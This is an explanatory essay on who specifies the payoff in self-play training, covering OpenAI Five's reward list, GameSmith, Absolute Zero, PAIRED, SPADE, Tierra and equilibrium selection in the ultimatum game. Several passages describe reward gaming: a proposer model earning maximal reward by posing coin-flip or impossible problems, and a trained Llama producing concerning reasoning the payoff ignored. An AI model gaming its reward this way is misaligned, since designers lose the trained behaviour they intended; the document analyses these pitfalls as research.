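The designers set a penalty of 0.6 for killing an enemy to reduce the total reward for a kill, which also brings a lot of gold and experience, each with its own reward. They also multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by 0.6^(T/10), where T is the number of minutes played. They did this because heroes grow so powerful that the late game would otherwise produce most of the reward, and the agent would neglect the opening. Before scaling, a barracks was worth more than winning the game, but half an hour in, it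 was worth about 1.3 and winning was still worth 5.

They then subtracted the average reward of the five enemies from each hero's reward. This made the whole list zero-sum, so neither team could profit from an event that helped both equally.

Another setting, which they called team spirit, controlled how far the heroes shared their rewards. If a hero's own reward was ρ_i and the team's average was ρ̄, the hero received

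r_i = (1 − τ)ρ_i + τρ̄.

Suppose one hero earns a reward of 1 and its four teammates earn nothing. With τ = 0, the hero keeps all of it. With τ = 0.3, it receives 0.76 and the others receive 0.06 each, and with τ = 1, all five receive 0.2. Berner and colleagues wanted heroes that played for the team, which means τ = 1. But early in training, full sharing made it hard to link a hero's reward to the actions that had helped, so they started τ at 0.3 and raised it as the heroes improved.

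The researchers wrote the list of rewards at the start of the project from their own knowledge of Dota 2, rewarding things that players generally agree are good. OpenAI Five's payoff thus included the kind of human advice that AlphaZero did without, and the surrounding rules added more. Hand-written scripts chose which items the heroes bought and controlled the courier, and the system played with only 17 of the game's 117 heroes.

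Someone who thinks a win-or-lose rule is enough can argue that the items on this list only sped up learning, and that OpenAI could have done without them given more computing power. There is some evidence for this from a small experiment in which Berner and colleagues removed everything except the reward for winning or losing. To their surprise, the agent still learned to beat a hand-written program consistently. It reached a skill rating of 155, against about 100 for the hand-written program, on a scale where a 10-point lead means winning roughly 85% of games.

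That agent needed far more practice than one trained on the full list, and it learned to play differently. The researchers watched it and judged that it played the opening less well but had learned to coordinate fights near the end. One would expect this from a payoff that arrives only when the game is over. However, the researchers also made the agent look an hour ahead instead of three minutes, so the experiment does not fully isolate the effect of the payoff. It also does not show how the two agents would have played after unlimited training.

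One way of adding rewards provably leaves the best strategy unchanged. The designer assigns a value to every state, then rewards the agent for moving to a better state and penalizes it for moving to a worse one, so that the total added reward between any two states is the same by every route. Berner and colleagues loosely modelled their list of rewards on this method but note that the guarantee does not cover their rewards. An agent could therefore have scored well on their list while winning less often than was possible. The results against professional teams suggest that any reduction in wins was small.

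### Games that a language model writes

OpenAI's team wrote a long payoff for one game, whereas the more recent *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses one short payoff for hundreds of games. Li, Zhang and colleagues had a language model invent these two-player zero-sum games and then trained other models on them. They built on SPIRAL, which had found that self-play on three hand-written text games improved a model's general reasoning, and that the shortage of games limited the improvement.

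The researchers supplied three templates, each based on one of the SPIRAL games: tic-tac-toe, a miniature form of poker called Kuhn poker, and a simple trading negotiation. Each template has fixed code that shows each player only what that player may see and assigns a reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The language model writes the rest, such as which moves are legal, what a move does and how to decide who has won, but it cannot edit the code that assigns the reward.

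Producing a game took several steps:

1. GPT-5, acting as designer, wrote the rules in ordinary language.
2. GPT-5, acting as engineer, turned them into code that fitted the template.
3. Automatic tests replayed the game many times. They checked, among other things, that it ended, that the two rewards summed to zero and that private information did not leak.
4. A model from another family, Qwen3-32B, wrote its own version from the same rules without seeing the first. If the two versions ever disagreed about a result, the researchers rejected the game.
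5. A final check removed duplicates of games already in the collection.

The designer proposed 80 games. The engineer managed to implement 76, and 75 of those passed the replay tests. The collection took in 26, and adding the three original games made 29 families. The researchers expanded these into 336 variants, of which 86 changed a rule, 77 changed the size of the game and 173 changed only the notation, such as the symbols on the board.

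Training had two stages. First Qwen3-32B played the games against itself, and a smaller model learned to imitate its reasoning and moves. Then the smaller model played against copies of itself and learned from the results. In this second stage each decision received the credit

A = R − b − kV(s),

where R is the result of the game, b is an estimate of the result to be expected from that seat in that game, V(s) is a rough value for the current position and k is a fixed weight. The estimate b matters because training visits each of the hundreds of variants only a few times. The researchers therefore combined the results of other recent plays of the same game with a prediction fitted across the whole collection. Neither b nor V(s) depends on the move the model chose, so subtracting them reduces the noise in training without changing, on average, which moves it reinforces. OpenAI Five's bonuses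 for gold and towers had no such property.

Li and colleagues tested four models on 13 benchmarks of mathematics, knowledge, logic and spatial reasoning. The figures are average percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Before training | SPIRAL's 3 games: imitation, then self-play | GameSmith: imitation, then self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.6, then 62.5 | 62.5, then 64.9 |
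| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 68.4, then 68.8 | 70.3, then 73.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1 | 42.7, then 42.9 | 47.9, then 48.8 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 62.7, then 63.8 | 65.1, then 65.4 |

Training on the invented games gave better results than training on the three originals for every model. For three of the four models, imitating the larger model's play in the invented games also worked better than imitating its answers to ordinary reasoning problems. The exception was Mistral-Nemo, which scored 53.7 with ordinary problems and 47.9 with games. Most of the improvement came from imitation, and the smaller model's own self-play added between 0.3 and 2.8 points.

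### Is one win rule a small burden?

Even if the payoff carries the designer's intent, one can reply that choosing it takes almost no work per game. GameSmith is the best evidence for this reply, because the same line of code, "+1 for a win, −1 for a loss", served 336 variants.

The count slightly overstates the support for the reply, because 173 of the variants are the same games in different notation. A more serious problem is that the fixed line only turns a game's result into a number, and each game has its own rule for who wins. In one of the invented games, a player who completes a straight line loses. In another, the winner is the player whose cards add up closest to a target without going over it. These rules determine which behaviour earns +1, and the language model had to write one for every game.

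Li and colleagues showed how easily this part can go wrong when they planted errors in the three original games to see whether their tests would detect them. When they reversed the rule for who had won, every automatic replay test still passed, because the rewards still summed to zero and the games still ended. Training on such a game would have taught a model to lose. Only the comparison with the second model's independent version revealed the error.

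That comparison misses any misreading that both models share, so the researchers also read the rules and code of ten games side by side. In eight games, the code matched the rules exactly. In one, the code added an ending that the written rules had left open, and in another it rounded scores in a way that changed the winner in 12 of 20,000 random trials. These faults are small and the procedure evidently works well, but it consists largely of checking that the code defines "win" as the designer intended.

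People also told GPT-5 what kind of games to write. Board games had to have no luck or hidden information and end within about 50 moves. Every proposal had to explain why playing well required step-by-step deduction. Negotiation games had to include trades that benefit both sides. The researchers had found a game in which every possible trade left at least one side worse off, so two sensible players never traded and always drew. Earlier tests had missed the problem because random players did trade.

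The payoff in training was also not purely win-or-lose. A response longer than 15,360 tokens (the chunks of text a language model reads and writes) received −1.5, a worse score than losing. This penalty, like the one for leaving the arena in hide-and-seek, covers something the designers cared about that the contest itself did not cover.

Still, there is a good deal of truth to the reply. Writing three templates, a page or so of instructions and a set of tests takes much less effort than writing hundreds of games by hand, and that effort does not grow with each new game. Variety also seems to matter more than any particular rule. When the researchers held the amount of training data constant and raised the number of game families from 4 to 23, the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base after imitation rose from 59.1 to 63.5.

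In GameSmith, the payoff had to carry little of the designer's intent. The researchers wanted better reasoning, not skill at card games, and almost any game that rewards careful thought will help with that. Even so, the gains matched the content of the games, which exercise deduction far more than recall. In Qwen3-4B-Base, imitation raised logical reasoning by 28.5 points and knowledge by only 6.7.

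A designer who wants a particular kind of behaviour has more to decide. Wu wanted a program useful to amateurs, and the goal of winning did not capture that. A company that wants a negotiating assistant has to decide how much weight the other side's interests deserve, which is the λ in Liao and colleagues' formula, because self-play will train a negotiator for any λ.

In these examples people had to specify only a single number, so they are better evidence that payoffs matter than that payoffs are laborious to write. Even OpenAI Five's long list is partly evidence against a heavy burden, because Berner and colleagues wrote it once, made only minor changes as the game was updated, and found that their first attempt worked fairly well. But they had two advantages that designers often lack. Dota 2 players already broadly agree on what good play looks like, and the team could test its list by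 seeing whether the agent won. The designer of a negotiating assistant has no final score to check whether λ should have been 0.2 or 0.5.

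## The view that the objective can be generated too

A designer who can't say whether a negotiating assistant should weight the other side's interests at 0.2 or 0.5 might prefer a system that works out the weight itself. People who hold the third view think this is possible because, they argue, a system that can invent its own tasks can also invent a standard of success for each one.

Their case has grown stronger since language models learned to write working programs, because a payoff rule is a short program. In GameSmith, a language model already wrote the rules for who wins, although nobody trained it to write better ones. If training improved the model that writes the rules along with the player, the copies would supply the standard they play under, and step 3 of the argument against self-play would fail. Evolution looks like a precedent, since it produced eyes and brains without anyone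 writing down a goal.

Another argument is that people will eventually have no choice but to let AI generate its own tasks. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that if AI surpasses human intelligence, it may have little left to learn from tasks that people set.

Judging these claims requires finding the rule that the machine did not generate and asking who chose it.

### A model that sets its own problems

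Absolute Zero trains one language model as both proposer and solver, on small programming problems. A round of training goes as follows:

1. The proposer sees a few earlier problems and writes a different one, which consists of a short Python program and an input for it.
2. A Python interpreter runs the program. The system discards the problem if the program crashes, returns nothing or uses a package from a list of risky ones. It also runs the program a second time and discards the problem if the two outputs differ.
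3. The system now has a program, an input and an output, and it hides one of them. The solver has to predict the output, or find an input that produces it, or write the program from examples of what it does.
4. The solver makes several attempts, and the interpreter checks each of them.
5. The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer earns an amount that depends on how often the solver succeeded. Training then updates the model on both roles.

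The solver loses 0.5 for a wrong answer in the right format and 1 for a badly formatted answer. The proposer also loses 1 for a problem that fails the checks. Zhao and colleagues started the process with a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and they say the model could have started without it.

Absolute Zero measured its results on three coding benchmarks and six in mathematics. Training raised the overall average of a 7-billion-parameter model, already specialised in code, from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model, trained on 57,000 problems that people had collected, scored 48.6. The Absolute Zero model's mathematics average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it had practised only on code. Some models trained on human-made mathematics problems still did better in mathematics, averaging up to 45.8.

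Zhao and colleagues chose a Python interpreter as the judge, but people wrote none of the problems or answers. Because the interpreter produces the right output for any program that runs, this one choice covers an unlimited supply of tasks, each of which might otherwise have cost hundreds of dollars to commission. It also took almost no work, since Python already existed. For code, people now have to specify nearly as little as they do for chess.

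The interpreter can check only whether an answer matches what a program does, not whether the problem was worth solving, whether a division of books and hats is fair, or how the solver reasoned. When Zhao and colleagues trained a version of Llama, Meta's language model, it occasionally produced lines of thought that they found concerning, and the payoff did nothing to discourage these as long as the answers were right. They called for work on safer training.

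### How to reward the proposer

The proposer also needs a payoff, which is hard to choose. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who earlier built champion poker programs, explained the problem in a June 2025 interview on the Latent Space podcast, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*. Suppose one model poses difficult mathematics questions and another tries to solve them. The first could ask for the product of two 30-digit numbers. That is difficult for a language model, but Brown doubted that learning to do it would be the kind of progress anyone wants. He said that outside games like Go there are many challenges in "deciding what you're optimizing for".

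The investment firm Amplify Partners quotes Brown as saying that if a teacher earns its reward when the student fails, "the teacher will pose impossible problems". According to the firm, he also objects to the obvious fix of rewarding the teacher when the student succeeds half the time, because the teacher could then flip a coin and ask which side it landed on.

Both traps are visible in a small calculation. Let p be the share of attempts in which the solver succeeds, and compare three possible payoffs for the proposer:

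| Solver's success rate p | 1 − p | 1 − p, but 0 when p = 0 | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.0475 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under 1 − p, the proposer gets the most reward for impossible problems, from which the solver learns nothing. Absolute Zero uses the rule in the middle column, which gives no reward for impossible problems but still gives the most for problems the solver almost never gets right. The rule p(1 − p) gives the most reward at p = 0.5, where the solver succeeds as often as it fails. But guessing a coin flip also has a success rate of 0.5, however long the solver trains, so a proposer that asked for such guesses would keep getting the highest possible reward while the solver learned nothing.

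Randomness can defeat the middle rule as well. A proposer that asks the solver to guess a random number from 1 to 20 gets a reward of 0.95, since p = 0.05. Absolute Zero largely prevents this by running each program twice. A program that flips a coin gives the same output both times only half the time. The proposer earns about 0.5 if the outputs match and loses 1 if they differ, for an average loss of 0.25. Rolling a die with more sides loses more, because the two rolls match less often.

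However, Brown's multiplication problem passes this check. In this problem, a program multiplies two 30-digit numbers and reports whether the thirtieth digit of the product is odd or even. The program gives the same output on every run, and a solver that can't do the multiplication will guess right about half the time. Unlike with a coin flip, the solver could in principle learn to get the answer right, but neither the interpreter nor any formula in the table can be used to determine whether this skill is worth having.

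Even the number of attempts affects what the proposer learns to write. The system doesn't know the solver's true success rate and has to estimate it from n tries. If the tries are independent, the middle rule pays, on average,

(1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ,

because the second term is the chance that every try fails, in which case the proposer gets nothing. With 8 tries this is highest at a success rate of about 26%, and with 64 tries at about 6%. Somebody who picks n to save computing power is therefore also choosing how hard the problems should be.

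Even so, people don't have much left to specify. The formula takes one line, contains nothing specific to programming, and could be used in any subject with a reliable judge. But it rewards a proposer for problems of a certain difficulty, so people have to choose the subject of those problems separately. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025), which also has one model write and solve its own problems, does this explicitly in a prompt that names a domain, such as "algebra word problems".

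Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, call proposer-and-solver training "Not Real Self-Play". They note that it isn't a zero-sum game and looks more like a system that plans its own curriculum. If so, it automates the part of a teacher's work that involves finding exercises at the right level, which is separate from deciding which subject to teach.

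### One problem from the user

*Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues, 2026) leaves the choice of objective to the user. The method starts with one hard programming problem that a model rarely solves. The model then writes related problems and practises on them before trying the original again.

The proposer sees the user's problem, some of the problems it has already written, and how often the solver got them right. It then drafts a new problem and a Python program that solves it. In a second pass, it rewrites the problem statement and the tests to fit what the program does, so it doesn't have to make all three agree in one pass. A filter removes programs that crash, run too long or always give the same output. The solver gets a reward of 1 if its own program passes every test and 0 otherwise. The two roles share one model, but each has its own set of adjustable weights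 on top to keep them from interfering with each other.

One of the target problems supplies a list of numbers and asks, for each number, for the largest common divisor of any group of K numbers that includes it. The proposer came up with a useful sequence of exercises:

1. Find the largest integer that divides at least K numbers in the list.
2. For every divisor, count how many numbers it divides.
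3. For each number, find its largest divisor that also divides at least K numbers in the list.

Together these exercises contain the idea needed for the original problem.

The proposer's reward is

1 − 2|p − ½|,

which is 0 when the solver always or never succeeds, 0.1 when p = 0.05 and 1 when p = 0.5. A coin flip would again earn the maximum. But the instructions ask for problems relevant to the target, and the accepted problem must come with a program whose output can serve as an answer key.

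Yoshiyama and colleagues tested the method on recent competition problems that their base model, Qwen3-8B, solved in some, but fewer than 70%, of 512 attempts. Practice raised the average share of correct programs among eight submissions by 35 percentage points, even though the method had no way to check answers to the target problem. It didn't help when the base model had almost no chance of a correct answer. They cite Chae, Alam and Rastogi's (2025) analysis of how Absolute Zero trains as evidence of a similar limit: a model that learns only from its own problems often improves only on what it could already occasionally do.

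The paper's subtitle, "Scaling without a Verifier", is accurate about the target problem, but the practice problems do have a verifier, since Python runs their reference programs. The user now has to supply only one problem, with no answer key or tests. That problem still determines what the model practises for, so if the user submits a pointless problem, the model will practise for that.

### Regret and the reward behind it

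A payoff based only on how often one solver succeeds can be the same for a coin flip as for a task that requires skill. In 2020, Michael Dennis, Natasha Jaques and colleagues proposed PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), which uses a payoff that compares two solvers instead. One agent builds environments, such as mazes, and two others try to solve them. The protagonist is the agent that the researchers want to train, and the antagonist is on the builder's side.

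An agent's regret in an environment is the gap between the best score anyone could have achieved there and the score the agent got. The best possible score is usually unknown, so PAIRED uses the antagonist's score in its place:

regret(e) = U_A(e) − U_P(e),

where U_A(e) and U_P(e) are the total rewards that the antagonist and the protagonist collect in environment e. The builder and the antagonist try to make this gap large, and the protagonist tries to make it small.

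Suppose an agent earns 1 for reaching a maze's exit and 0 otherwise. These invented cases show why the builder has reason to make useful mazes:

| Environment | Antagonist's average | Protagonist's average | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with a sealed exit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open corridor to the exit | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Guess a coin flip to open the exit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Maze that only the antagonist has mostly learned | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

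The builder gets no reward for impossible mazes or coin flips. Once the protagonist does as well as the antagonist on a maze, the builder gets no reward for that maze either, and has to find a harder one that the antagonist can still solve. The PAIRED researchers reported that this produced increasingly complex environments without a hand-made curriculum, and that the protagonists performed better in very unfamiliar environments than agents trained by other methods.

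This is a real advance on the formulas for a single solver, but regret still depends on a reward function that somebody has already chosen, because U_A and U_P are totals of reward. In the maze, agents earn reward for reaching the exit. If PAIRED's designers had instead rewarded them for visiting as many squares as possible, the same builder, using the same regret formula, would have had an incentive to build quite different mazes. The designers also supplied the general form of the environment and let the builder set only certain features, such as the position of the walls.

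Regret can't rule out Brown's multiplication problem either. If the antagonist has learned to multiply 30-digit numbers and the protagonist hasn't, regret is high, and the builder should set more multiplication. The formula separates tasks an agent could learn from tasks it couldn't, but it has no term for whether a task is useful.

Regret also makes the overall size of rewards matter when a builder chooses among several games, though their size doesn't matter within a single game. The builder compares the games' regrets, and doubling the rewards in one game doubles its regret. A designer who sets the rewards for different tasks therefore also decides how much attention each task will get.

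With PAIRED, people describe one family of mazes and one goal instead of drawing mazes and putting them in order. This saves much work on the environment but almost none on the payoff, whose description was already short. The saving is also less certain in practice than in theory. According to Amplify Partners, in later maze experiments, choosing high-regret mazes from a random sample worked better than training an agent to build them.

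### When the model writes the reward function

SPADE applies the idea of regret to environments whose reward functions the model writes itself, which makes it the most direct challenge to step 3 of the argument. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SPADE*, again use one language model in two roles, an environment designer and an agent:

1. The environment designer receives a document from a large collection of texts and some earlier environments that produced high regret. It writes a new environment as a Python program, which determines the starting position, what each action does and what earns reward.
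2. Automatic checks discard programs that don't run.
3. The same model writes a hint of a few sentences. Its instructions ask for the key insight and forbid giving away the exact answer.
4. As the agent, the model plays the environment 16 times with the hint and 16 times without it.
5. The agent learns from the rewards in the program. The environment designer learns from the difference that the hint made.

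That difference is the average score with the hint minus the average score without it. It estimates regret, with the hinted agent in the role of PAIRED's antagonist. In one game the hint raised the average from 0 to 1, and in another from 0.30 to 0.65. If the hint makes no difference, the agent may have already mastered the game, or the game may be too hard for it even with the hint.

The machine does write the agent's payoff rule, and writes it well. Liu and colleagues' largest model, trained with machine-written rewards, improved from an average of 50.2 to 58.3 on eight benchmarks of mathematics, science, coding and reasoning. It reached 53.0 when trained on 400 existing environments that people had engineered by hand. The advantage over the hand-built set was smaller for two smaller models, at 1.6 and 1.7 points, and those models did better at competition mathematics with the hand-built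 set. But anyone who holds that people must write each reward function has to explain why a model did better overall with rewards that no person wrote.

As a description of the agent, then, step 3 is false for SPADE. The environment designer also needs a payoff, though, and people wrote that one. Besides regret, it includes a score for difficulty:

payoff = 0.4 × regret + 0.6 × difficulty score.

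The software first sets negative regret to zero and scales regret to between 0 and 1. The difficulty score is highest when the agent wins between 40% and 60% of its games without the hint, and falls steadily outside that range. Liu and colleagues chose the range and the weights, giving the difficulty score more weight than regret.

A game of guessing coin flips would fall in the middle of the range and score the full 0.6 for difficulty, but it would score nothing for regret, because no hint could help. A game of equal difficulty in which a hint does help scores higher, so the regret term still steers the environment designer away from coin flips. The formula as a whole discourages them less than PAIRED's, which gives such a game a score of zero.

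People also chose which skills the games should exercise. Liu and colleagues listed six, among them logical deduction, spatial reasoning and causal inference, and trained on three at a time. They supplied 10,000 documents on mathematics and 5,000 on science because a model that draws only on its own output tends to repeat the same patterns. In a second version, the environments consisted of simulated software tools and a user's instructions. The prompt for this version specified the same general type of task as the planned tests but included none of the test questions. The largest model gained 13.9 points on the test that most resembled its practice environments, and 5.7 and 3.6 on the two others.

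Liu and colleagues also prove that, under idealised assumptions, the two roles can settle only when the agent plays every valid environment as well as possible without a hint. Performance is measured by the reward function inside each environment, so if the environment designer writes a game that rewards useless behaviour, an agent that satisfies the theorem will excel at that behaviour.

Even so, this saves a lot of work. The main run replaced its 24 games every four rounds for 400 rounds, so nobody had to write reward functions for 2,400 games. People still wrote one formula, a list of skills, a few prompts and some checks. Each of these choices affects every game, so a badly chosen difficulty range would distort all 2,400, whereas a mistake in a hand-written reward function spoils only one environment. Like OpenAI Five's team, the designers could test their choices because suitable benchmarks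 already existed.

### Survival as the payoff

Every method so far includes a formula that people wrote. Research on artificial life offers a way to do without one. In 1990 the ecologist Thomas Ray wrote a program of 80 instructions that only copied itself, and released it into Tierra, a simulated computer he designed. Copying sometimes went wrong, so some descendants differed from their parent. As the memory filled up, a routine called the reaper removed programs, usually the oldest first, though errors brought a program's removal forward.

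Tierra, Ray's system of self-copying programs, had no score. Programs that were quick to copy themselves became common, and the others disappeared. Parasites of 45 instructions soon appeared, which had lost the code for copying and used a neighbour's instead. Later, some hosts resisted the parasites, and other programs took over a parasite's processor time to copy themselves. One descendant reproduced with only 22 instructions. Ray hadn't described or ranked any of these strategies, so Tierra is as good a candidate as any for a system without an objective written by people.

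The reply is that Ray had decided what counted as food, death and reproduction, and selection depended on all three. Food was processor time, death was removal by the reaper, and reproduction was copying instructions into free memory.

Tierra's programs took turns on the processor. Ray could make the length of a program's turn proportional to Lᵃ, where L is the number of instructions in the program and a is a number he chose. A program has to copy each of its instructions, so the work of reproducing grows roughly in proportion to L. The number of turns it needs is then roughly proportional to

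L / Lᵃ = L¹⁻ᵃ.

With a = 0, every program gets equally long turns, and an 80-instruction program needs about twice as many turns to reproduce as a 40-instruction one, so short programs win. With a = 1, length makes no difference, and with a above 1, longer programs reproduce faster. By setting a, Ray chose whether programs were likely to become short or long, so the exponent acts as a payoff even though no program receives a score.

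Researchers who wanted something more specific than survival had to specify what they wanted. Avida, a similar but later system, gives its self-copying programs extra processor time for performing logical operations on numbers. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features* (2003), Richard Lenski, Charles Ofria and colleagues used it to test whether evolution could produce a complicated operation called EQU, which checks whether two inputs match, bit by bit. They rewarded nine operations. Performing the simplest ones doubled a program's processing speed, harder ones multiplied it by 4, 8 or 16, and EQU multiplied it by 32.

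EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. When the researchers removed the rewards for the eight simpler operations and left only the one for EQU, it evolved in none of 50. The programs lived, died and copied themselves in both experiments, so the difference came from a list of bonuses that people had written, much like OpenAI Five's rewards for gold and towers. Evolution found the code for EQU, often by routes that no programmer would have taken, but it did so because Lenski and colleagues had rewarded logic operations.

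Leibo, Perolat and colleagues added population growth to self-play in *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The method is named after Thomas Malthus, who argued that populations grow when incomes rise. A group grows when its members earn a higher average reward and shrinks when they earn less. As it grows, the easy ways of earning reward become more crowded, which gives agents a reason to try others. Leibo and colleagues found that this pushed agents into strategies that ordinary exploration did not reach, and that it was better than standard self-play at producing groups that specialised and divided up the work.

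This setup clearly has an objective, because a group's growth depends on rewards that the designers attached to events in its world. The need to survive adds a reason to keep exploring but does not change the reward function.

Using survival as the objective leaves designers less to specify, but how much less depends on what they want. Ray wanted to see what would evolve, so any result was interesting, and he had to specify little beyond a world in which copying was possible. The same is true of a researcher who wants variety for its own sake. (Rewarding an agent for keeping many outcomes within its reach, known as empowerment, is another attempt to avoid specifying a task.) But a company that wanted its negotiating assistants to evolve would have to decide which ones get copied. If it copied those that closed the most valuable deals for their own side, it would be selecting for λ = 0. If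 it also counted how well the other side did, it would have to choose how much weight to give that.

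## What self-play settles on outside two-player zero-sum games

The three views differ over who or what writes the payoff rule, but none of them settles whether that rule is enough to determine how the trained agent behaves. In chess and Go it is very nearly enough, because of the minimax theorem, proved in 1928. In games with more than two players, or with interests that partly agree, agents trained under the same payoff rule can behave quite differently. A company could therefore find the right weight for the other side's interests and still get a negotiating assistant it didn't want.

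### The minimax theorem

In a two-player zero-sum game, let u(x, y) be the first player's average payoff when the first player uses strategy x and the second uses y. The second player's average payoff is then −u(x, y). A strategy can be mixed, meaning it picks among moves at random with fixed probabilities.

A cautious first player looks for the strategy with the best worst case, which guarantees max_x min_y u(x, y). A cautious second player looks for the strategy that limits the first player most, which holds the first player to min_y max_x u(x, y). John von Neumann proved that in any finite game these two numbers are the same:

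max_x min_y u(x, y) = min_y max_x u(x, y) = v.

The number v is the value of the game, and a strategy that secures it is a minimax strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, v is 0 and the minimax strategy plays each move a third of the time.

A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, the Nash equilibria are exactly the pairs of minimax strategies. There may be several, but they are interchangeable. Suppose (x, y) and (x′, y′) are both equilibria. Then

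u(x, y) ≤ u(x, y′) ≤ u(x′, y′).

The first step holds because y is the second player's best reply to x, so a switch to y′ cannot hurt the first player. The second holds because x′ is the first player's best reply to y′. The same argument with the labels swapped gives u(x′, y′) ≤ u(x′, y) ≤ u(x, y), so all four numbers are equal. Lecture slides from the University of Pisa use the term "shuffling equilibria" for combining one player's strategy from one equilibrium with the opponent's strategy from another, which still gives an equilibrium.

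This matters for self-play because an agent trained only against copies of itself must eventually play other opponents. If two laboratories each train a Go program to a minimax strategy, the programs may have different styles, but neither needs to know how the other trained to be safe against it. The lecture notes for *NETS 412*, a University of Pennsylvania course on game theory, warn that none of these results holds for games in general.

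### How self-play can go round in circles

The theorem guarantees that a minimax strategy exists, but training still has to find it. The simplest form of self-play trains each new version to beat the last. As *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) explains, this assumes that a version that beats its predecessor also beats all earlier versions. The assumption fails in rock-paper-scissors, where versions go from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Each version beats the one before it, but the fourth is identical to the first.

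In fictitious play, an old remedy, each new version replies to the average of all earlier play. If the record so far contains r rocks, p papers and s scissors, then rock earns in proportion to s − p against it, paper to r − s and scissors to p − r. A player who starts with one rock, and switches moves whenever two are equally good, next plays two papers, then three scissors, three rocks, three papers and so on. After 300 rounds the record contains 100 rocks, 101 papers and 99 scissors. *Zero-Sum Games* (Endriss, 2024) presents a convergence result for fictitious play in zero-sum games.

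Only the average converges, however. The player in this example never stops cycling, so a designer who released the latest version would get an agent that always plays the same move, such as scissors or paper.

Newer methods make the latest version itself converge. One approach penalises the agent for straying too far from a reference strategy, such as choosing moves at random. *EMAgnet* (2026) describes this family of methods and notes that self-play without such a penalty can cycle or diverge in games with hidden information. However, according to *NashDreamer* (2026), one popular version with a fixed reference and a constant penalty converges to a slightly different kind of equilibrium, so an opponent can always exploit the agent a little.

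The remedy for cycling can be simple. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) compared training methods across five large games with hidden information, using more than 7,000 training runs. The specialised methods, including those based on fictitious play, did no better than general-purpose ones. *EMAgnet* adds that the general-purpose methods had a strong pull towards random play, which still limited the cycling.

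### Brown's argument about Go and poker

Noam Brown told Latent Space that many people see self-play as the next and perhaps last step towards superintelligence. They reason by analogy with AlphaGo, which first learned from human games, then improved by searching ahead, and finally became superhuman through self-play. Language models have been through the first two stages.

Brown thinks the analogy breaks down at the third stage. Self-play worked so well in Go because it converges to a minimax strategy in two-player zero-sum games, which is what people want in Go. Brown calls this convergence guaranteed, but the guarantee holds for methods like fictitious play and not for training each version only against the one before it.

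Even in two-player poker, the minimax strategy isn't obviously the right one. It won't lose to anyone on average, but a human expert can take more money from a weak opponent, for example by bluffing constantly against someone who always folds. The same trade-off appears in rock-paper-scissors when an opponent plays rock half the time and each of the other moves a quarter of the time. The minimax strategy, which plays each move at random with equal probability, only breaks even on average against this opponent, while always playing paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter. But a player who always plays paper will lose every round if the opponent switches to scissors.

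| Strategy | Average against this opponent | Average against the worst opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Each move a third of the time | 0 | 0 |
| Always paper | 0.25 | −1 |

The payoff rule is the same for both strategies, but which is better depends on the opponent, whom the rule doesn't specify. Brown recalls that the developers of poker programs chose safety over profit from weak players, and that "conveniently, that's exactly what self-play converges to". The developers also had a practical reason, since in the mid-2010s a program needed about 10,000 hands to learn an opponent's habits, while a good human player needed perhaps a dozen.

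*Lecture 06* (2025), a set of notes on a lecture that Brown gave at Berkeley that October, records a suggestion that what people often want is a "population best response". This is the strategy x that maximises

Σ P(o) · u(x, o),

where the sum runs over possible opponents o, and P(o) is the chance of meeting each one. Self-play fills in P with copies of the agent. In a two-player zero-sum game this does little harm, because a minimax strategy is safe whatever P turns out to be. In other games somebody has to get P right, and an attendee, erinjerri, in *UC Berkeley Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, reports Brown's conclusion that an agent meant to perform well with people may need data on people.

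### Eleven ways to split ten dollars

The ultimatum game is one of the simplest games in which the guarantee fails. One player, the divider, offers the other, the responder, a share of $10. If the responder accepts, they split the money that way, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. Suppose offers are in whole dollars and the responder's strategy is the smallest offer it will accept.

Suppose the divider offers $3, keeping $7, and the responder's minimum is $3. The divider would get nothing if it offered less and would keep less than $7 if it offered more. The responder would get nothing if it raised its minimum. Neither can gain by changing alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. The same reasoning applies to every whole-dollar offer from $0 to $10, so there are eleven equilibrium splits, with the divider keeping anywhere from $0 to $10.

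Self-play could settle on any of the eleven splits, and the training score wouldn't show which. If two copies of a model take turns as divider, each averages $5 a game whatever the split, because the shares add up to $10 and each copy plays each role half the time. The split affects the score when separately trained models play each other. Suppose model A has learned to offer and accept $2, and model B to offer and accept $5.

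| Pairing | What happens | Average for each player |
|---|---|---|
| A with a copy of A | $8 and $2, taking turns | $5 |
| B with a copy of B | $5 and $5 | $5 |
| A with B | B refuses A's offer of $2, and A accepts B's offer of $5 | $2.50 |

Half the deals fell through when these models were paired, even though each was playing its side of an equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game, two minimax strategies would have lost nothing by being paired.

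Adjusting the payoff doesn't help much. In the negotiation experiment, the weight λ set how much each player cared about the other's score. In the ultimatum game, all eleven splits remain equilibria for any λ from 0 to 1, so neither of the values the designer couldn't choose between, 0.2 and 0.5, determines who gets what. The theorem applies again only when players care about nothing except being ahead, which is the case λ = −1. The game is then zero-sum with value 0, and the players either split the money evenly or make no deal.

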